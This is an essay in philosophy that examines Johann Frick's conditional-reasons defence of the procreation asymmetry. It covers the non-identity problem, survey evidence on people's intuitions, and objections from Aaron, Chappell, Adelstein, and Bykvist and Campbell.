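# Johann Frick's conditional-reasons defence of the procreation asymmetry

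## What the procreation asymmetry says and why it is hard to defend

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many people there will be. One of its puzzles is an apparent imbalance in how we think about having children. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to conceive a child whose life will contain little but suffering. Yet many of us do not think that a couple who could have a happy child go against any moral reason by deciding not to. The philosopher Johann Frick thinks this imbalance is real, and explains it by claiming that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He set out the argument in his Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), discussed human extinction in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), and published the central argument as *Conditional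 Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020).

The procreation asymmetry combines two claims. If a future person would foreseeably have a life not worth living, that in itself gives us a strong moral reason not to create them. If a future person would foreseeably have a life worth living, that alone gives us no moral reason to create them. Jan Narveson first discussed the pair in 1967, and Jeff McMahan named it in 1981. The asymmetry allows that a couple may have other reasons to have a child, such as wanting one or having a daughter who wants a brother. It also doesn't assume a particular theory of well-being. "Happy life" and "miserable life" are shorthand for a life worth living and a life not worth living, on whichever theory is correct.

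Frick distinguishes these claims about reasons from two parallel claims about outcomes, that creating a miserable life makes the world worse, all else equal, and that creating a happy life does not make it better. Consequentialists usually argue about the outcomes, because they treat facts about goodness as prior to facts about what we ought to do. Frick instead holds that the claims about outcomes are true because the claims about reasons are. So an opponent can't simply assume that a world with more happy people is better, since that question is part of the argument about reasons.

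The asymmetry also has weaker versions. McMahan's original wording allowed for some reason to create happy people, though a weaker one than our reason against creating miserable people. Another version limits the claim to a neutral range of well-being, within which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. We would have some reason to create a person whose life would be good enough to exceed that range. Frick defends the unqualified asymmetry and thinks his defence would adapt to these versions. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, distinguishes reasons that can require an act from reasons that can only justify or commend it, and applies the asymmetry to the requiring kind. A child's prospective happiness might then justify having the child, or even make it admirable, without making it wrong to decline.

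Earl argues that even a weak requiring reason to create happy people has awkward results. Someone who could have a happy child without burdening anybody would sometimes do wrong by not having one. As the philosopher Melinda Roberts has argued, we would also sometimes be required to create a new person when we could have prevented an existing person's suffering. And anyone who has gone childless for a year without weighing the happiness of the child they might have had would have fallen short as a conscientious agent. The conflict with preventing suffering is harder to dismiss than this last charge, which is the least persuasive of the three because we overlook slight reasons all the time and nobody thinks worse of us for it.

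Frick adds a point from John Broome, who argued against the intuition for almost fifteen years but admitted that he still felt its pull. When we judge the value of safer roads, we count the well-being of the people whose lives we save but ignore that of all their descendants, although it is predictable and generally much larger. If creating happy lives mattered in itself, this omission would be an enormous error. Giving up the second half of the asymmetry can also lead to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, on which enough additional lives barely worth living could outweigh a loss of well-being among people who were all very well off.

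### Two objections any defence must answer

Frick holds that a defence of the asymmetry is ad hoc unless it can answer two challenges. One is what he calls the Objection from Benefit. We have reasons to benefit existing people, for instance by saving their lives, and creating a person with a good life also seems to benefit that person. A defence must therefore explain why the benefit gives us a reason to act in the first case but not in the second.

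Frick doesn't think it is enough to reply that existence can't benefit anyone. The argument for that reply is that if existing were better for a person than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for that person, but there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Following McMahan, Frick allows that a life can be good for the person who lives it, without being better than some alternative, if the good things in it more than make up for the bad. McMahan calls such goods "existential" benefits and distinguishes them from "ordinary" benefits, which go to people who exist already or whose existence doesn't depend on the act. The objection therefore remains even if existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because we still need to know why existential benefits give us no moral reason to create people.

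The common view that reasons not to harm are stronger than reasons to benefit does not explain the asymmetry either. Our reasons against creating miserable lives seem about as weighty as our reasons against making existing lives miserable, so whether a person already exists makes little difference to our reasons not to harm them. But it seems to determine whether we have any reason to benefit them. If reasons to benefit were simply weaker, they would be weaker for existing and possible people alike, which could not explain why the reason to benefit someone by creating them should vanish.

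We accept that a child's life being bad for the child is a reason against creating the child. According to the Objection from Symmetry, a child's life being good for the child should then be a reason in favour. Replying that merely possible people don't matter would explain why happiness gives us no reason to create a child, but it would also remove the reason against creating a miserable one.

### The non-identity problem and four theories

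Many attempts to explain the asymmetry fail because of another problem that Parfit raised. In Frick's Non-Identity Case, a woman has decided to have a child. Depending on when she conceives, she will have either X, who would have a moderately happy life, or a different child, Y, who would have a very happy one. She would lose nothing by waiting to have Y. Frick uses no figures, but suppose X would have a well-being of 20 and Y 60, where zero separates lives worth living from lives not worth living. Almost everyone thinks she has a strong moral reason to have Y. Yet having X is not worse for X, who would otherwise never exist, or for Y, who would then never exist.

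In the Same-Person Case, by contrast, the woman has already conceived X, and a simple procedure with no drawbacks during pregnancy would give X a life at wellbeing level 60 instead of 20. Skipping it would therefore be worse for X. Frick thinks the reasons in the two cases are comparable in strength, but he does not go as far as Parfit, who claims there is no moral difference between them. Skipping the procedure may wrong X, whereas having X instead of Y wrongs nobody.

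Put beside the asymmetry, the Non-Identity Case looks paradoxical. Y's 60 units of well-being are no reason to have Y in preference to no child, and yet they seem to give a strong reason to have Y in preference to X. Here is how four theories fare:

| Theory | Reason against a miserable child | No reason for a happy child | Y at 60 over X at 20 | X at 60 over X at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
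| Presentism | No | Yes | No | No |
| Actualism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asymmetrical necessitarianism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Totalism ranks outcomes by their total of well-being minus ill-being. Having Y adds 60 and having X adds 20, so the woman should have Y. But having X also adds 20 compared with having no child. Totalism therefore contradicts the second half of the asymmetry, because it implies that she has as strong a reason to have X rather than no child as she has to raise an existing person's well-being by 20.

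Presentists give moral weight only to people who exist now. Frick finds this view in some passages by the philosopher David Heyd. Presentism implies that we have no reason to create a happy child for that child's sake, but also no such reason to avoid creating a miserable one, since neither child exists yet. According to Frick, it gives no reason to choose the better option in the Non-Identity Case or the Same-Person Case.

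Actualists count everyone who ever lives, given what we in fact do. Parfit proposed this as the best explanation of the asymmetry, though he rejected it himself. On this view, creating a miserable child is bad for someone who exists, whereas nobody has a complaint if we don't create a happy child. But actualists have no ground for criticising the woman if she has X. He exists, his life is good for him, and no alternative would have been better for him. Y's 60 doesn't count, because Y never exists.

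Frick illustrates a worse difficulty with a case he calls the Actualist's Dilemma. We must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. The sensible choice is J. But if we create J, then J is actual and K is not, so only J's agony counts and we should have created K. If we create K, the same reasoning implies that we should have created J. Whichever option we take is wrong and the other would have been right, whereas in an ordinary moral dilemma every option is wrong. An act's rightness therefore depends on whether we perform it, which gives no guidance to someone trying to decide. Similarly, once we have created a happy child, it becomes true that not creating the child would have been wrong.

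Earl judges actualism more harshly than Frick does. He treats people whose existence depends on our choice as merely possible until we have created them, so an actualist who is still deliberating has no reason to avoid creating a miserable child. They disagree because Earl considers who is actual before the choice is made, whereas Frick considers who is actual after it.

Asymmetrical necessitarianism avoids that instability. Ben Bradley formulated the view without endorsing it. It scores an act by adding up the positive well-being of "necessary" people, those who will exist whichever option we take, and subtracting all the negative well-being the act produces for anyone. A child with a well-being of −30 lowers the score by 30, and a happy child whose existence is optional adds nothing, which gives both halves of the asymmetry. The view also gives the right answer in the Same-Person Case,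 because X exists on either option. In the Non-Identity Case, though, neither child is necessary, so having X and having Y both score 0, even though one child would have a well-being of 20 and the other 60.

Bradley's formula also does little to answer the Objection from Symmetry, since it counts everyone's misery but only some people's happiness without giving a reason for the difference. Frick thinks such theories differ from totalism on whose well-being matters, when they should differ on how it matters.

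### How many people share the intuition?

Frick claims that the asymmetry strikes many people as highly plausible. The economist Dean Spears (2019) tested this claim in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*. He recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read about a happy couple with two children who saw reasons for and against having a third and were undecided. They then judged whether each of seven facts, presented in random order, was an ethical reason for having the child, an ethical reason against, or ethically irrelevant. One fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that the child's life would be especially bad and not worth living. The rest were distractors, such as the child being good at sports.

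Of 232 participants, 74.1% treated both the good life and the bad life as relevant, and only 12.5% gave the asymmetric answer. In a second version, with 186 new participants and a nine-point scale, the figures were 74.7% and 15.1%. Spears also found that people who saw the happy life before the miserable one were less likely to count both (in the first version, about 68% against 80%). This effect appeared mainly among those who did badly on three trick arithmetic questions. He takes this as a sign that the asymmetry is a quick reaction which reflection tends to correct. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for his main result, because when he made some participants do the arithmetic first, the effect on how much good lives counted was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.077).

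Jonas Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounds make the experiment invalid. A happy child may be a joy to parents and siblings. News that the child will be happy also removes a worry, for instance about severe illness, which is different from supplying a reason in favour. Some participants may have had religious reasons for procreation in mind, or may have thought that happiness weakens the reasons against having a child without weighing in favour of having one. "In favour" was the best available answer for participants who thought any of this, including anyone who holds the asymmetry in Earl's sense, on which happiness can justify having a child without requiring it.

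Spears had tried to control for effects on other people. In a further experiment with 264 participants, half read that everyone except the new child would be just as well off either way, and this made no difference to their answers. Aaron replies that the parents in the story might not know this and might still worry about duties to their existing children.

Aaron also noticed a tension in Spears's own data. In the follow-up experiments, each participant saw a single quality of life, from 0 to 10, and even at 10 no more than roughly 47% counted it in favour of having the child. This may be partly because the "irrelevant" option in the follow-ups added that the fact might still matter to the couple for non-moral reasons, and some people who would otherwise have ticked "in favour" may have chosen it instead. Three quarters is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of people who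 see a moral reason to create happy people. But Aaron shows only that confounds could have inflated the figure, not by how much, and nothing in the data suggests that nearly everyone accepts the asymmetry.

In the later *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues avoid some of these problems by leaving out the parents. They asked 157 people to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and to rate how much better or worse it would be with one more person, either extremely happy or extremely unhappy. On a seven-point scale with 4 as "equally good", the happy addition averaged 5.06 and the unhappy one 3.08, so each moved the rating about as far from 4. A second study, with 369 people and a starting population of either nobody or ten billion, found the same symmetry.

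These questions are about outcomes, so the answers are only indirect evidence about reasons. The added person was also as happy as anyone could be, and someone who believes in a neutral range with an upper limit could agree that such a life makes the world better. Other studies in the same paper found evidence of an asymmetry when people judged whole populations, since they wanted noticeably more happiness than suffering before calling a population good overall. Stijn Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, thought the two sets of results seemed contradictory. In a summary of the evaluations, David Reinstein quotes Bruers as having only "weak confidence" that people lack the asymmetry intuition, because their answers may depend on which other populations are available. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

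Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, accepts that no questionnaire is perfect but asks whether an intuition that takes so much philosophy to isolate is still one people have before they theorise. The question is awkward for philosophers who take the asymmetry as given and build a theory around it. Frick also relies on the intuition, but he offers premises about why people's well-being matters and tries to derive from them that the happiness a person would have is no reason to create that person.

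## Frick's argument that there is no reason to create happy people

Frick begins with a disagreement about how we should respond to good things. On a teleological view, the only proper response to something good is to promote it, which means ensuring that as much of it exists as possible, and the only proper response to something bad is to prevent it. G. E. Moore held such a view. He thought of good things as those that ought to exist for their own sakes, and of the right act as whichever one brings the most good into existence. Frick calls reasons to promote good things or prevent bad ones state-regarding, because they are reasons to bring about one state of the world rather than another.

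If well-being is something to promote, it makes no fundamental difference whether we make existing people better off or add new people who will have some well-being. Frick states this as the Transfer Thesis: if there is reason to increase a value among its existing bearers, there is also reason to increase it by creating new bearers. He thinks this thesis leads totalists to reject the asymmetry.

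Frick objects to how this picture treats people. We can promote a property such as wisdom by causing more people to have it, but it is hard to say what it would mean to promote a particular person, such as the philosopher Tim Scanlon, who supervised the dissertation, or Baloo the bear. We love, respect and care for particular people, and a theory on which promotion is the only response to value leaves out these attitudes. It also values each person for something another person could supply just as well, as we value a tool for what it does and would accept any other that did the same. This makes people interchangeable containers for well-being. Counting happy lives instead of units of well-being wouldn't help, since one happy life could still replace another. Frick thinks well-being matters because people matter, not the other way around.

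Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends utilitarianism, thinks this charge confuses two views a utilitarian might hold. On the first, only the sum of well-being has ultimate value, so each person does matter merely as a contribution to the sum. On the second, each person's well-being is a separate ultimate good. If a utilitarian who holds the second view lets Ann lose something so that Ben can gain more, she thinks Ben's gain outweighs Ann's loss without replacing it. She doesn't treat people as interchangeable, but she still thinks there is reason to create Cara, whose well-being would be a further good of the same kind.

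Chappell is right that the charge doesn't apply to this second view. It counts against one way of valuing people, but it leaves open whether the good in a possible person's life is a reason to create that person. Frick's better evidence against the Transfer Thesis comes from values other than well-being.

### Justice, promises and desires

We have strong reasons to treat each other justly. If justice were something to promote, we would also have reason to create more people so that they could treat each other justly, which Frick finds plainly absurd. It would also follow that no society could be perfectly just, because it could always add to its justice by adding members. On his account, the demands of justice come from actual people, who can ask us to justify how we treat them. Meeting those demands makes the world better, but only because we had reason to meet them. He thinks something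 similar is true of liberty, equality, honesty, loyalty, health and several other values.

Frick's closest parallel to procreation is making a promise. If I know I won't be able to walk your dog tomorrow, I have a reason not to promise that I will, but knowing that I will be able to gives me no reason to promise. Frick explains this by saying that a promise gives you a claim on what I do, and that my reason to keep it depends on someone having that claim. He calls such reasons bearer-dependent. His central proposal is that all our moral reasons to benefit a person are also bearer-dependent, because they hold only if the person exists.

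Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, replies that promising differs from procreation because a kept promise adds no good. Promising to bring a friend cookies and then bringing them is no better than bringing them without having promised, whereas breaking the promise disappoints your friend and damages trust. So someone who wants to promote good and prevent bad will avoid promises they would break, and won't make promises just to keep them. Sometimes there is a reason to make a promise because making it does some good itself, such as cheering up a friend on a terrible morning. Frick accepts that a happy life is good for the person who lives it, so a teleologist can agree with him about promises and still think that we have reason to create happy people.

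Aaron's reply about justice depends on what sort of value justice has. If injustice is bad and just treatment is merely neutral, justice is like promising. If justice matters only because it makes people's lives go better, then the claim that we needn't create people who would treat each other justly is an instance of the claim that we needn't create people whose lives would be good, and gives that broader claim no independent support. If justice is something people owe each other once they cooperate, then even existing people have no justice-based reason to begin cooperating, so existing and new people don't differ here as they do with well-being. Aaron adds that we have reason to extend a happy person's life, but none to extend it merely so that the person can go on treating others justly.

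These replies remove most of the support that Frick's analogies seemed to give. He still has a point against anyone who thinks that we should promote whatever is good and that just relations are good in themselves, apart from their effects on people's lives. But utilitarians are the asymmetry's main opponents, and many of them don't think just relations are good in themselves.

The analogies look stronger if the same pattern turns up in enough unrelated places. Li, in *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, finds it in our reasons to acquire desires and beliefs. Mary has no desire for a new drug, but if she tries it she will want it intensely every morning. She has a reason not to try it if her dealer has no steady supply, but being able to get as much as she likes for free would not by itself give her a reason to try it. (Li asks us to suppose that the unsatisfied desire would cause Mary no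 displeasure, so her reason isn't just to avoid a bad feeling.) In Li's other case, Jane will believe whatever she reads in a certain book about how much a cloud weighs. She has a reason not to buy the book if it is wrong, but no reason to buy it just because it is right, unless she cares about the weight of clouds.

Li traces all three patterns to what he calls the Foreseen Value Asymmetry. If an act would make things worse once we had done it, that is a reason against doing it, but if it would make things better once we had done it, that is not by itself a reason to do it. Li illustrates the principle with actualism, on which creating a happy child is better than not creating one if we do it, but not if we don't. Combined with this view, Li's principle implies the procreation asymmetry. It also keeps our reasons the same whichever option we take, which ordinary actualists can't guarantee.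 Li defends the principle by arguing that we shouldn't be able to justify an act by doing it and thereby producing the reasons for it. He sees no such problem with acts that produce reasons against themselves, just as we might let a government agency restrict its own activities but not authorise them after the fact.

Li gives some support to the asymmetry, but not to Frick's explanation of it. Li sets Frick's account aside when looking for a unified explanation because desires and beliefs lack the dignity or rights that may make a person matter. A teleologist can also answer Li's cases in the way Aaron answers promising. Aaron discusses a case similar to Mary's, in which you could make someone who can't scratch her own nose want you to scratch it. Creating this desire and then satisfying it leaves her no better off than leaving her alone would. But if a child would benefit from learning an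 instrument, there is a reason to encourage the child to want to. Mary's desire and Jane's belief seem more like the nose case, and Li grants that the intuition about beliefs is strongest when they are trivial.

Christoph Fehige and Ulla Wessels have argued that a satisfied desire is never better than no desire at all. If that were true and well-being consisted in satisfying desires, a happy life would be like a kept promise. But then even the best possible life would not be good for the person living it, and Frick doesn't want to defend the asymmetry by accepting that.

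### The argument from moral status

Frick also argues directly that there is no reason to create happy people, and he regards this argument as indispensable. He later explains both halves of the asymmetry using normative standards, which are tests that apply to an outcome only if whatever grounds them exists in it. He concedes that this explanation would beg the question without the earlier, separate argument.

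The argument uses "matters" in two senses. When we say it matters that something is the case, we mean roughly that there are reasons to bring it about or to be in favour of it. When we say that a person matters, we mean that we have reasons to take account of that person's interests, rights and claims. Suppose we could create Ada, who would be happy, and we don't. Frick's argument then goes as follows:

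1. It is a matter of moral concern that Ada is not happy only if Ada's well-being matters.
2. Ada's well-being matters only if, and because, Ada matters.
3. Ada matters only if, and because, she has moral status, and her moral status depends on her properties.
4. In a world where Ada never exists, she has no properties.
5. So in that world it is of no moral concern that Ada is not happy.
6. If we had had a reason to create Ada, our failure to act on it would be a matter of moral concern.
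7. So we had no reason to create Ada just because she would be happy.

Frick thinks people have moral status because things can be good or bad for them and they can have reasons and choose ends, but his argument would also work with other accounts of moral status. Adapting a remark of Jonathan Bennett's, he says that we can deplore a person's lack of happiness but have no reason to deplore the absence of a person who would have been happy.

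A utilitarian of Chappell's kind need not reject premise 2, although it reverses the totalist's order of explanation. They can accept that Ada's happiness would matter because Ada would matter. The argument depends mostly on the move from 5 to 7, and in particular on what "moral concern" means there. If it means that there is something to regret on Ada's behalf, step 5 is plausible, but premise 6 is no longer obvious, since we might pass up a reason to create Ada without having anything to regret on her behalf. If it means only that we had a reason to do otherwise, premise 6 is trivially true, but 5 no longer follows, because the reason might come from the world in which Ada exists, has moral status and is happy.

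The same difficulty arises if Ada would have been miserable. In the world without her she has no properties, so her not suffering does not matter morally there either. If that settled what reasons we had, we would have had no reason to avoid creating her.

Frick deals with this in a footnote to the 2020 paper by distinguishing the reasons we have *in* a world from the reasons we have *against* a world. Ada can give us a reason against a world only if she exists in it, but we can have that reason even in a world where she never exists. So her misery counts against the world in which she suffers, even if we never bring that world about, whereas her missing happiness doesn't count against the world without her, because she isn't in it.

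Chappell replies that if Ada's misery in one possible world can count against that world, her happiness in another can count in favour of that one, since she exists in both. Frick rejects the idea that we should create people because this benefits them, on the grounds that reasons which derive from a person's existence can't also be reasons to create that person. Chappell points out that one could argue in the same way that such reasons can't be reasons to prevent the person from existing, though Frick needs them to be.

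Frick's distinction does not answer this. It explains how someone who never exists can give us a reason, which he needs for the miserable child, but it covers only reasons against worlds. The two sides disagree about whether there are also reasons in favour of worlds. Frick can't reply that we have a moral reason only where ignoring it would leave someone with a complaint. That would distinguish a miserable child, who could complain about having been created, from a happy child we never created, who couldn't complain. But Frick thinks that the woman who has X at 20 instead of Y at 60 goes against a strong moral reason while wronging nobody. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, reach a similar verdict on his account as a whole. They argue that it explains the asymmetry only by relying on a further asymmetry, which it leaves unexplained.

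### Acting for someone's sake

Aaron finds another argument in Frick's 2020 paper. Our reasons to benefit people and to avoid harming them are reasons to act for their sake. We can't create a happy person for that person's sake, because that person doesn't exist yet, but we can avoid creating a miserable person for that person's sake. If so, the asymmetry follows.

Aaron accepts the claim about our reasons for the sake of argument and asks what "for their sake" means. It might mean only that we are moved by what would be good or bad for the person, rather than by what would be good from the point of view of the universe. In that sense we can avoid creating miserable people for their sake, but as McMahan suggested to Aaron in correspondence, we can also create happy people for theirs. Or the phrase might presuppose that the person exists, as when you do something for a friend's sake. In that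 sense we can't create happy people for their sake, but it seems we can't refrain from creating miserable people for their sake either.

Frick might avoid this by appealing to a wide-scope conditional reason, one to make it true that if we create someone, we make that person happy. Here "for that person's sake" can refer to whoever the "if" clause introduces. If the person would unavoidably be miserable, we can make the conditional true only by not creating them. Aaron responds with a mirror-image reason, one to make it *false* that if we create someone, we do not make that person happy, which we can do only by creating a happy person.

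Aaron's mirror image looks like a trick because it just restates a reason to create a happy person in a more complicated form. Frick's conditional does the same with a reason not to create unhappy people, since it is equivalent to "we don't create someone without making that person happy". Calling a reason conditional therefore doesn't explain why we should have Frick's reason but not Aaron's.

### Adelstein's sequence argument

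Aaron and Chappell mainly try to show that Frick hasn't established his conclusion, whereas Adelstein (2024), in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, argues that it is false. Suppose that pressing a button creates a happy person who will live to 70 and gives a stranger an extra year of life. You can then press a second button, which cancels the stranger's extra year before it begins and lets the new person live to 90.

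| Buttons pressed | Stranger's extra years | New person's lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Never exists |
| First only | 1 | 70 |
| Both | 0 | 90 |

Adelstein's argument has three principles. According to Generative Improvement, you should press the first button, even though the second will then become available, because it benefits a stranger, creates a happy person and makes nobody worse off. According to Modification Improvement, you should then press the second, because the new person is now certain to exist and would gain 20 years, while the stranger would lose one. According to Sequential Desirability, if you should press both buttons in turn, you should also press a single button that has the same effects. But that button would just create a happy person who lives to 90, so there is a reason to create a happy person. Anyone who thinks these benefits are too small can make them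 larger, since Adelstein only needs a big enough benefit at each step.

Frick can hardly deny Modification Improvement, because his bearer-dependent reasons to benefit the new person apply in full once that person is certain to exist. He has some motive to deny Sequential Desirability, since on his view the reason to press the second button arises only because you pressed the first, and no such reason supports pressing the single button. But denying it wouldn't be enough, because he would still have to say that you should press the two buttons one after the other, even though this only creates a happy person.

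His best option is to deny Generative Improvement in cases where you can foresee pressing the second button. The only reason to press the first button was to give the stranger an extra year, and you know that the stranger won't get it. A commenter, MichaelStJules, made this reply on *I Have A New Paper Out Arguing Against The Asymmetry*, Adelstein's summary of the paper under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog (2024). He argued that we should decide what to do now by working backwards from what we would do later.

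Adelstein thinks it is irrational to turn down an option because it would lead to another option worth taking. Suppose the first button would give the stranger 10 units of well-being, and a rival button would give only 8 but would never make the second button available. On the reply just given, you should press the rival. That is odd, but Frick can partly defend it, because the stranger would receive the 8 units and would end up with none of the 10. People also reason this way in ordinary life. Someone who would like to pay for a stranger's operation may know that if they had a child, they would rightly spend the money on the child instead. It would be strange for them to count the operation as a reason to have the child.

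Adelstein also gives a version of the argument about which outcomes are better, which Frick can't answer by predicting what you will do. The world where you press only the first button is better than the world where you press neither, and the world where you press both is better still. If "better than" is transitive, the world where you press both is better than the world where you press neither, and those two worlds differ only by an extra happy person.

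Frick's dissertation suggests a reply. To solve Parfit's related Mere Addition Paradox, he challenges a version of the principle that how two options compare doesn't depend on which other options are available. He could say here that pressing only the first button is better than pressing neither when those are the only options. If the new person could also have lived to 90, dying at 70 gives them less than they could have had, and this may cancel out the stranger's extra year. Adelstein's two comparisons would then not both hold when all three outcomes are possible. But Frick would have to accept that whether it is better to give a stranger another year and create someone happy can depend on whether a second button is available, even if nobody presses it.

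## Why there is still reason not to create miserable people and to prefer the happier child

If our reasons to care about someone's well-being depend on that person's existence, it is hard to see how a child's misery could count against creating the child. Frick answers that our reasons come from tests that some outcomes fail.

Frick calls such a test a normative standard. Its ground is whatever gives it its force, and its scope is the set of outcomes in which that ground exists at some time. "At some time" matters because we can still have reason to keep a promise to someone who has died. If an outcome within the scope fails the standard, we have a reason to avoid it. If it passes, the standard gives us no reason against it. An outcome outside the scope can neither pass nor fail.

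You need a working oxygen mask to climb Mount Everest, but not to stay in the lowlands. Lacking a mask is a reason not to climb, but having one is not in itself a reason to climb. Frick treats procreation the same way. The well-being standard applies because a child exists and has moral status, so it doesn't apply if there is no child. A child with a well-being of −20 fails the standard, and a child at 60 meets it. We therefore have a reason to avoid creating the miserable child, but no reason to create the happy child rather than none.

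Frick admits that standards are asymmetrical, since failing one gives us a reason and passing one does not. So if his argument from moral status fails, appealing to them only describes the asymmetry. The Everest example doesn't help much here, because a mask lets you breathe on the mountain, which you could have done at home, whereas a happy life contains things that are good for the person living it.

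### The Threshold Requirement

Frick turns the well-being standard into what he calls the Threshold Requirement, which we can read in two ways:

- **Narrow scope:** if you create a person, you have a reason to make that person's life at least worth living.
- **Wide scope:** you have a reason to make it true that, if you create a person, that person's life is at least worth living.

Frick rejects the narrow reading, on which you acquire a reason concerning the child's well-being only if you create the child. Some children have conditions so severe, such as Tay-Sachs disease, that in his view nothing anyone did could make their lives worth living, so on this reading their parents would have a reason to do the impossible. Frick is undecided about whether there can be such reasons, and puts more weight on a different problem, which is that a reason you acquire only if you create the child can't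 be a reason against creating the child. On the wide reading, you have the reason all along, and you can comply with it by having no child.

We still need an argument to get from a reason to make a conditional true to a reason to do anything in particular. The analogous inference fails for necessity. Necessarily, if there is water in the glass, there is something in the glass. But from the fact that there is water in the glass, it doesn't follow that there is necessarily something in it. Some philosophers value wide-scope reasons because such reasons seem to block this kind of inference. They think we have a reason to make it true that if we have an end, we take the necessary means to it, but they don't want to conclude that a would-be poisoner has a reason to buy poison.

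Frick therefore allows the step only in special circumstances. He follows the philosopher Patricia Greenspan in using an operator, U, which means that the agent can't alter the truth of what follows it at the time of action. If R means "you have a reason to make it true that", his two rules are:

1. From R(if p, then q) and U(p), infer R(q).
2. From R(if p, then q) and U(not q), infer R(not p).

According to Frick, the poisoner is no problem for Rule 1, because as long as she can still buy the poison, she can also give up her plan.

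Now let p be "you create Ada" and q be "Ada has a life worth living", and suppose any life Ada could have would be at −20. You can't make q true, because Ada will be miserable if you create her and will have no life at all if you don't. So U(not q) holds, and by Rule 2 you have a reason not to create her. You have this reason whether or not Ada ever exists.

If Ada's welfare would instead be 60, you could make q true by creating her, so Rule 2 doesn't apply. You could also decline to create her, so p isn't unalterable and Rule 1 doesn't apply either. Neither rule therefore gives you a reason to create her. Once she exists, Rule 1 gives you a reason to make her life worth living.

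| Outcome | You create Ada | Ada has a life worth living | If you create Ada, she has a life worth living |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child | False | False | True |
| Happy child (60) | True | True | True |
| Miserable child (−20) | True | False | False |

Bykvist and Campbell point out, in an earlier version of their article included in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (Roussos and Bowman 2021), that this derivation also gives us a reason not to create a child whose life would be exactly neutral, which seems wrong. Frick can fix this by changing "at least worth living" to "at least neutral".

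Aaron notices a gap that is harder to close. Rule 2 covers misery that nobody can alter, but the asymmetry is also about misery that we can merely foresee. A couple might be able to bring up a child well but know that they will neglect it so badly that its life won't be worth living. They can alter this, so Rule 2 gives them no reason not to have the child. Frick could widen Rule 2 to cover whatever you foreseeably won't do. But "if p, then q" is equivalent to "if not q, then not p", so this would also widen Rule 1. A poisoner who will foreseeably stick to her plan would then have a reason to buy the poison. Frick may be able to tolerate this result, because he doesn't himself accept the wide-scope account of means and ends.

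### How the account favours the happier child

X's life would be worth living at a well-being level of 20 as well as at 60, so the Threshold Requirement can't explain why the woman in the Same-Person Case should have the procedure that would raise X's well-being. Frick therefore says that outcomes can satisfy a standard to different degrees. If the only mask available were the kind Edmund Hillary had in 1953, and it met your need for oxygen, the mask would give you no reason to stay at home. But if you could choose between that mask and a modern one, you should take the modern one. Similarly, you may keep a promise to meet someone at the station at noon well enough by arriving slightly late, and better by arriving on time.

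Frick draws the Principle of Greater Satisfaction from such cases. If two outcomes satisfy the same standard to different degrees, you have a reason to choose the one that satisfies it more rather than the other. Applied to procreation, this becomes the Maximization Requirement: if you are going to create X, you have a reason to create X at 60 rather than at 20. The reason is only contrastive, so it doesn't follow that you have any reason to create X at 60 rather than nobody. It may also weaken as lives get better, but Frick thinks you always have some reason to make your child happier.

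In the Non-Identity Case the children are different people, and each grounds a different standard. Frick therefore adds the Principle of Standard Selection, under which someone who must choose between outcomes governed by different standards of the same kind has a reason, other things being equal, to choose the one that better satisfies its own standard. Under the Selection Requirement, which applies this principle to procreation, if the woman is going to have a child, she has a reason to have Y, at a well-being level of 60, rather than X, at a level of 20.

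Suppose that nothing matters in her choice except the well-being of the child she might have. Then the account has these implications:

| Options | Reason from the child's well-being | What she may do |
|---|---|---|
| No child, or X at 20 | None either way | Either |
| No child, or Y at 60 | None either way | Either |
| X at 20, or Y at 60 | To have Y rather than X | Have Y |
| All three | To have Y rather than X | Have no child, or have Y |

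Bykvist and Campbell ask why she shouldn't be indifferent between X and Y if she should be indifferent between having either child and having none. That would follow if having either child were exactly as good as having none. But on Frick's view, she has no reason either way because the well-being standard doesn't apply when there is no child. She can still compare X and Y by how well each life satisfies its standard.

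The last row has an odd consequence. A woman who isn't willing to wait for Y may remain childless, but it would be wrong for her to have X, even though X would be happy. Having X would have been fine if Y had not been possible. But it is hard to hold this against Frick in particular, since it follows for anyone who thinks that she needn't have a child and that it would be wrong to have X when she could have Y.

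### Comparing how well different lives go

Frick supports the Selection Requirement by claiming that once we create someone, we have a reason to want that person's life to go as well as possible in an absolute sense. If a congenital illness limits a child to a mediocre life, we have a reason to regret this for the child's sake, even though nobody could have given that child a better one. By having Y, the woman brings the world closer to how she would ideally want it to be.

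The word "absolute" matters because of an objection from Chappell. Suppose 20 is the best life X could have, while Y gets 60 but could have had 100. If we compared each life with its own maximum, X would score 100% and Y only 60%, so we should prefer X. We might even have to prefer worms living as well as worms can to people living at 99% of their capacity. Frick avoids this by measuring everybody on one scale with no upper limit.

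Chappell doubts that a single scale fits the rest of the view. A happy chicken's life lacks the richness of a human life, but we have no reason to lament this for the chicken's sake. Frick could reply that chickens and people ground different kinds of standard, and his principle only compares standards of the same kind. This seems a fair reply about chickens, but if he said the same about a child with a severe congenital condition, he would give up some of the cases he wants the Selection Requirement to cover.

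Bykvist and Campbell object that if there is no limit to how well a life can go, no life is closer than another to going as well as possible. If there is a limit, and we have a reason to regret every shortfall from it, we have less to regret with Y than with X, but nothing to regret if there is no child. This suggests that we should have no child rather than Y. If we instead have a reason to be glad of a happy life, and more reason the happier it is, then Y does better than X, but it also seems to do better than no child. Frick could insist that regret counts against creating someone while gladness doesn't count in favour, but then he is just asserting the asymmetry again.

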